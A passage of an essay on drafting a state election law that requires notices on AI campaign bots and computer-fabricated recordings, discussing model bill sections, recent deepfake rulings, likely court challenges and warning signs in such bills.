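| "anyone may sue" | Lets opponents time a complaint for the last week of a campaign | 281 Care Committee v. Arneson |
| Nothing about knowledge | Punishes people who share a fake in good faith | Smith v. California (1959), on booksellers who did not know what was in their books |

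One advantage of the draft over AB 2839 is that "mislead" covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, but letting anyone sue would undo much of that advantage. In a footnote to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Park observed that nobody sues over a fake that helps him. A law that covers both kinds of fake may therefore punish only hostile speech in practice.

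### A stronger rule

The stronger version requires notices and bans nothing. Courts have not fixed any of its numbers, so a legislature could change them.

> 1. A "campaign bot" is a system that a deployer sets up to send voters messages that no person reads first. A "fabricated recording" is computer-made or computer-altered audio, image or video that a reasonable person would take for a genuine recording of a real person saying or doing something she did not say or do.

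Both definitions depend on facts the deployer knows, so no official has to guess from a post whether a machine wrote it. The first definition covers text messages, which California's bot law may not cover. The second excludes harmless editing. Hawaii's law did not, and Judge Park agreed with the plaintiffs that it could cover any change to an image, however small.

Montana's SB 25, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025), uses a broader definition. It also covers altered recordings that give a "fundamentally different" impression from the original, which could include the clip that cut off JD Vance's sentence. But an official would then have to decide what Vance had meant. The narrower definition avoids that dispute but lets a campaign mislead voters by cutting a real recording. It also does not cover invented witnesses and crowds, which the European label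 probably does.

> 2. This Act applies to candidates, parties and political committees, and to anyone else who spends more than $5,000 a year on election messages. It covers campaign bots and fabricated recordings that depict a candidate or discuss a candidate or ballot measure, whether they support or oppose it, in the 60 days before a general election or the 30 days before a primary.

The rule covers messages that reach voters about a choice on their ballot, whether or not they criticise anyone. This viewpoint neutrality also matters in a facial challenge, because under Iancu v. Brunetti (2019) a state cannot save a viewpoint-based law by listing its lawful uses. Judge Park found it less clear whether a state may do so for a law that is only content-based, and she compared the lawful and unlawful applications of Hawaii's law "in an abundance of caution". The rule's time limits match those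 in the federal law on television election ads, whose required notices the Supreme Court upheld in Citizens United.

A legislature could instead cover bots on every subject all year, as the European Union does. That would weaken the charge that it had singled out politics, but the law would then reach artists and hobbyists. The narrower rule remains content-based, and it misses networks that cost less than $5,000 to run, some of which could be large.

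> 3. A deployer must begin a campaign bot's first message with "This is an AI system, not a person" and must not let the bot deny it later. A fabricated recording must carry the words "This scene is computer-generated" or "This voice is computer-generated". In video, the words must be at least 4% of the picture's height and stay on screen for four seconds from the start of the fabricated scene. In print, they must appear beside the image in 12-point type. In audio, someone must read them once before the fabricated voice begins.

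The rule takes its type sizes from Montana but not its wording, because Montana's 22-word notice takes at least eight seconds to read aloud, while this rule's four words take about two. Montana's notice would use more than half of a 15-second radio spot. In No on E v. Chiu, San Francisco stopped defending its spoken donor list at about that share.

Like "Made with AI", the neutral wording will leave some viewers unaware that the candidate never spoke the words. Montana requires its notice to stay on screen for the whole video. A four-second notice is easier to defend, but it will be missing from any repost that shows only the end of the scene.

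> 4. A deployer breaks this Act only if it knows that its system is sending unread messages or that the recording is fabricated. Deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge.

The state does not have to prove intent to deceive, which California's bot law requires. Montana's "should have known" standard is at the other extreme. Hawaii punished recklessness about the risk of harming a candidate, and Judge Park thought this made the law harder to understand without narrowing it.

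Requiring actual knowledge leaves a gap for autonomous agents. If Rivera's agent invents a video of her opponent and publishes it before anyone on the campaign sees it, the campaign has not broken the rule. The enforcing agency can close the gap by writing to the campaign about the video, which would give the campaign actual knowledge. A rival's letter should not have the same effect, because rivals would send one about every effective ad.

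> 5. This Act does not apply to satire or parody, to anyone who reports or comments on a recording and makes clear that it may not be genuine, to messages between people who know each other, or to a bot that no reasonable person would mistake for a human being.

The rule needs a satire exemption even though it covers only believable recordings. Hawaii argued that a reasonable viewer could not believe self-described satire, but the Babylon Bee showed that people had mistaken its jokes for news. The other plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image that some viewers would believe, showing President Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* criticizes the Hawaii law for not accounting for satirists' speech interests. California's exemption covered only labelled satire and failed in court. An exemption for all satire, however, would also protect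 a liar who claims afterwards to have been joking.

The news exemption protects news coverage no matter who produces it, so a blogger gets the same protection as a television station. I drafted it this way because the California and Hawaii courts both treated lighter rules for broadcasters as discrimination between speakers. The exemption for private messages addresses another problem in the Hawaii case, where the state's lawyer conceded that the law covered a direct message seen by one person.

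> 6. The deployer must provide the notices in section 3. Platforms, broadcasters and people who repost a message have no duty under that section. Separately, a company that offers the public a chatbot as part of its business must state at the start of each conversation that the user is dealing with an AI.

The weak draft required platforms to police other people's speech. Under AB 2839, a recipient could seek damages from someone who had only reposted a fake (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Putting the duty on the deployer avoids both problems, but an unlabelled copy can then circulate lawfully after the original deployer has paid its fine.

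The chatbot provider's notice covers every subject, so the state can defend it as product information. The notice is one true sentence about what the product is, which puts it on the factual side of the line drawn in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez. A report on the chatbot's political bias would give voters more information but would probably face strict scrutiny. With only the notice, a voter learns that she is talking to an AI but not that its developer tuned it to favour Rivera.

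> 7. Only the state ethics commission may enforce this Act. It must dismiss a complaint about an exempt message within ten days, and it must give a first-time violator 48 hours to add the notice. It may then ask a court for a civil fine of up to $1,000 for each advertisement or bot. Before it seeks the name of an anonymous speaker, it must show a court evidence of a violation and a need for the name.

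The ten-day limit responds to events in Montana. According to AI Challenge Watch, a candidate complained about Dan Bartel's mailers on April 20, 2026, and the commissioner sent an investigation letter nine days later. The commissioner did not concede that the mailers were satire until August.

Alternatively, the rule could let candidates sue. A candidate has a stronger incentive to act than a commission and can ask for a quick order. But candidates can also sue as a campaign tactic, and a broad right to sue makes the law itself easier to challenge. Hawaii let any organisation sue if it represented voters "likely to be deceived", and Judge Park cited the number of potential plaintiffs as one reason the satirists faced a credible threat.

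Relying on a commission makes enforcement slower and weaker. A $1,000 fine after the election means little to a committee that spends millions, and commissioners may have partisan loyalties. The commission will also receive complaints mostly from candidates under attack, so it should check a random sample of ads to find flattering fakes as well.

> 8. The campaign-bot notice, the recording notice and the chatbot provider's notice are separate rules. If a court strikes one down, the others remain in force. If a court strikes down an exemption to one of these rules, that rule is no longer in force either.

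AB 2839's severability clause did not help because the parts California wanted to keep would have singled out satirists and candidates depicting themselves. A severability clause works only if each remaining part makes sense on its own.

The last sentence of the rule prevents a speaker's successful challenge from leaving a broader law in place. In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), the Supreme Court found that an exception in the federal robocall ban made the ban unconstitutional, removed the exception and kept the ban. The consultants won their constitutional argument but still could not make their calls. The drawback for the state is that a successful challenge to the satire exemption would also end the recording notice.

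### Four plaintiffs

Suppose a satirist spends $8,000 promoting a realistic video in which Rivera's cloned voice promises to tax dogs. If the state required her to label it, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny and rule for her. The rule exempts satire, so the case should end before a court reaches that question. The commission should confirm in writing that it will not enforce the rule against her. Hawaii's officials argued that their law did not cover the plaintiffs' jokes but never promised not to enforce it against them, and Judge Park treated the lack of a promise as a credible threat of prosecution.

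The satirist's case shows that the boundary of satire is unclear. Montana's commissioner called the altered flag pictures satire. Janet Ellis, the state senator who introduced SB 25, stressed that the committee had "started with a real image of the candidates", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). If officials can view the same mailer differently, a cautious satirist may still add a label that the law does not require.

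A political committee has the best chance of defeating part of the rule. The state will ask for exacting scrutiny and cite No on E, which applied that test to notices on committees' ads. The committee will cite the California and Hawaii deepfake rulings, which both quote X Corp. v. Bonta to support applying strict scrutiny even to a pure transparency measure if it compels noncommercial speech. The state can answer that those laws prohibited messages and applied to individuals, while this one requires a notice from organised spenders. California's appeal over AB 2839 may settle part of the dispute. Groups including the Montana First Amendment Society (2026) filed a brief supporting the challengers in that appeal in March.

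Under exacting scrutiny, the campaign-bot notice would probably survive, and the recording notice would have a somewhat better than even chance. Under strict scrutiny, the recording notice would probably fail, because a judge would again point to fact-checking and voter education as less restrictive alternatives. The recording notice is vulnerable because it discloses how a scene was made, while the Supreme Court has upheld election notices that disclose who is speaking. The committee would also cite the experiments in which AI labels reduced trust in candidates. The state needs its own evidence that viewers mistake fabricated scenes for real ones and that these four words correct the mistake.

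An AI developer that sells a chatbot would challenge only the provider's notice. A court would apply Zauderer review, or intermediate scrutiny if it limits Zauderer to deceptive advertising, and the state should win under either. Section 230 does not help the developer, because the notice concerns its own product. The provider's notice is hardest to defend when a newspaper offers subscribers a chatbot that answers questions about candidates. The newspaper would argue that the chatbot is part of its journalism, and a court might treat the notice as compelled noncommercial speech.

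The anonymous activist spends $40 a month on an AI agent that criticises the mayor. The rule does not cover the activist, so a court would probably dismiss his suit for lack of standing. If the commission pursued him anyway, he could rely on McIntyre and would almost certainly win under strict scrutiny. But outsiders cannot see how much an account costs to run. The commission cannot tell whether an operator is exempt without learning who he is, and it cannot ask a court for his name without evidence of a violation. It will therefore have to drop many complaints, which protects the activist but equally protects a well-funded group posing as one. The political committee will use this gap to argue that the state requires labels from open campaigns while ignoring the hidden networks that deceive voters most.

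A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction has to sue promptly. Mary Franson's 16-month delay also defeated her appeal in the Minnesota case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

### Warning signs in a bill

A judge or legislative lawyer reading a new bill should look for these signs of trouble:

- The trigger uses words such as "harm", "injure" or "undermine confidence", so flattering fakes escape.
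- The preamble complains about negative portrayals of politicians, even though the operative text is neutral.
- The bill prohibits a message and then allows it if the speaker adds a label.
- The required label contains "deceptive", "false" or "manipulated".
- Nobody has tried the notice on a ten-second video, a small print ad and a text message.
- A broad term such as "digital technology" has no definition.
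- The exemptions list types of company instead of types of activity.
- Someone whom the message neither depicts nor harms can sue over it.
- A rival's complaint starts an investigation before anyone checks whether the message is exempt.
- A company has to predict or rate a political danger instead of reporting a fact about its product.
- The legislative file contains no real example of the problem and no discussion of milder measures. Hawaii's file showed neither.
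- The state's lawyer cannot say whether a well-known video would break the law, as happened in California with the Harris parody.
- Once the doubtful provisions are crossed out, the remaining text applies mainly to satirists or to one kind of speaker.
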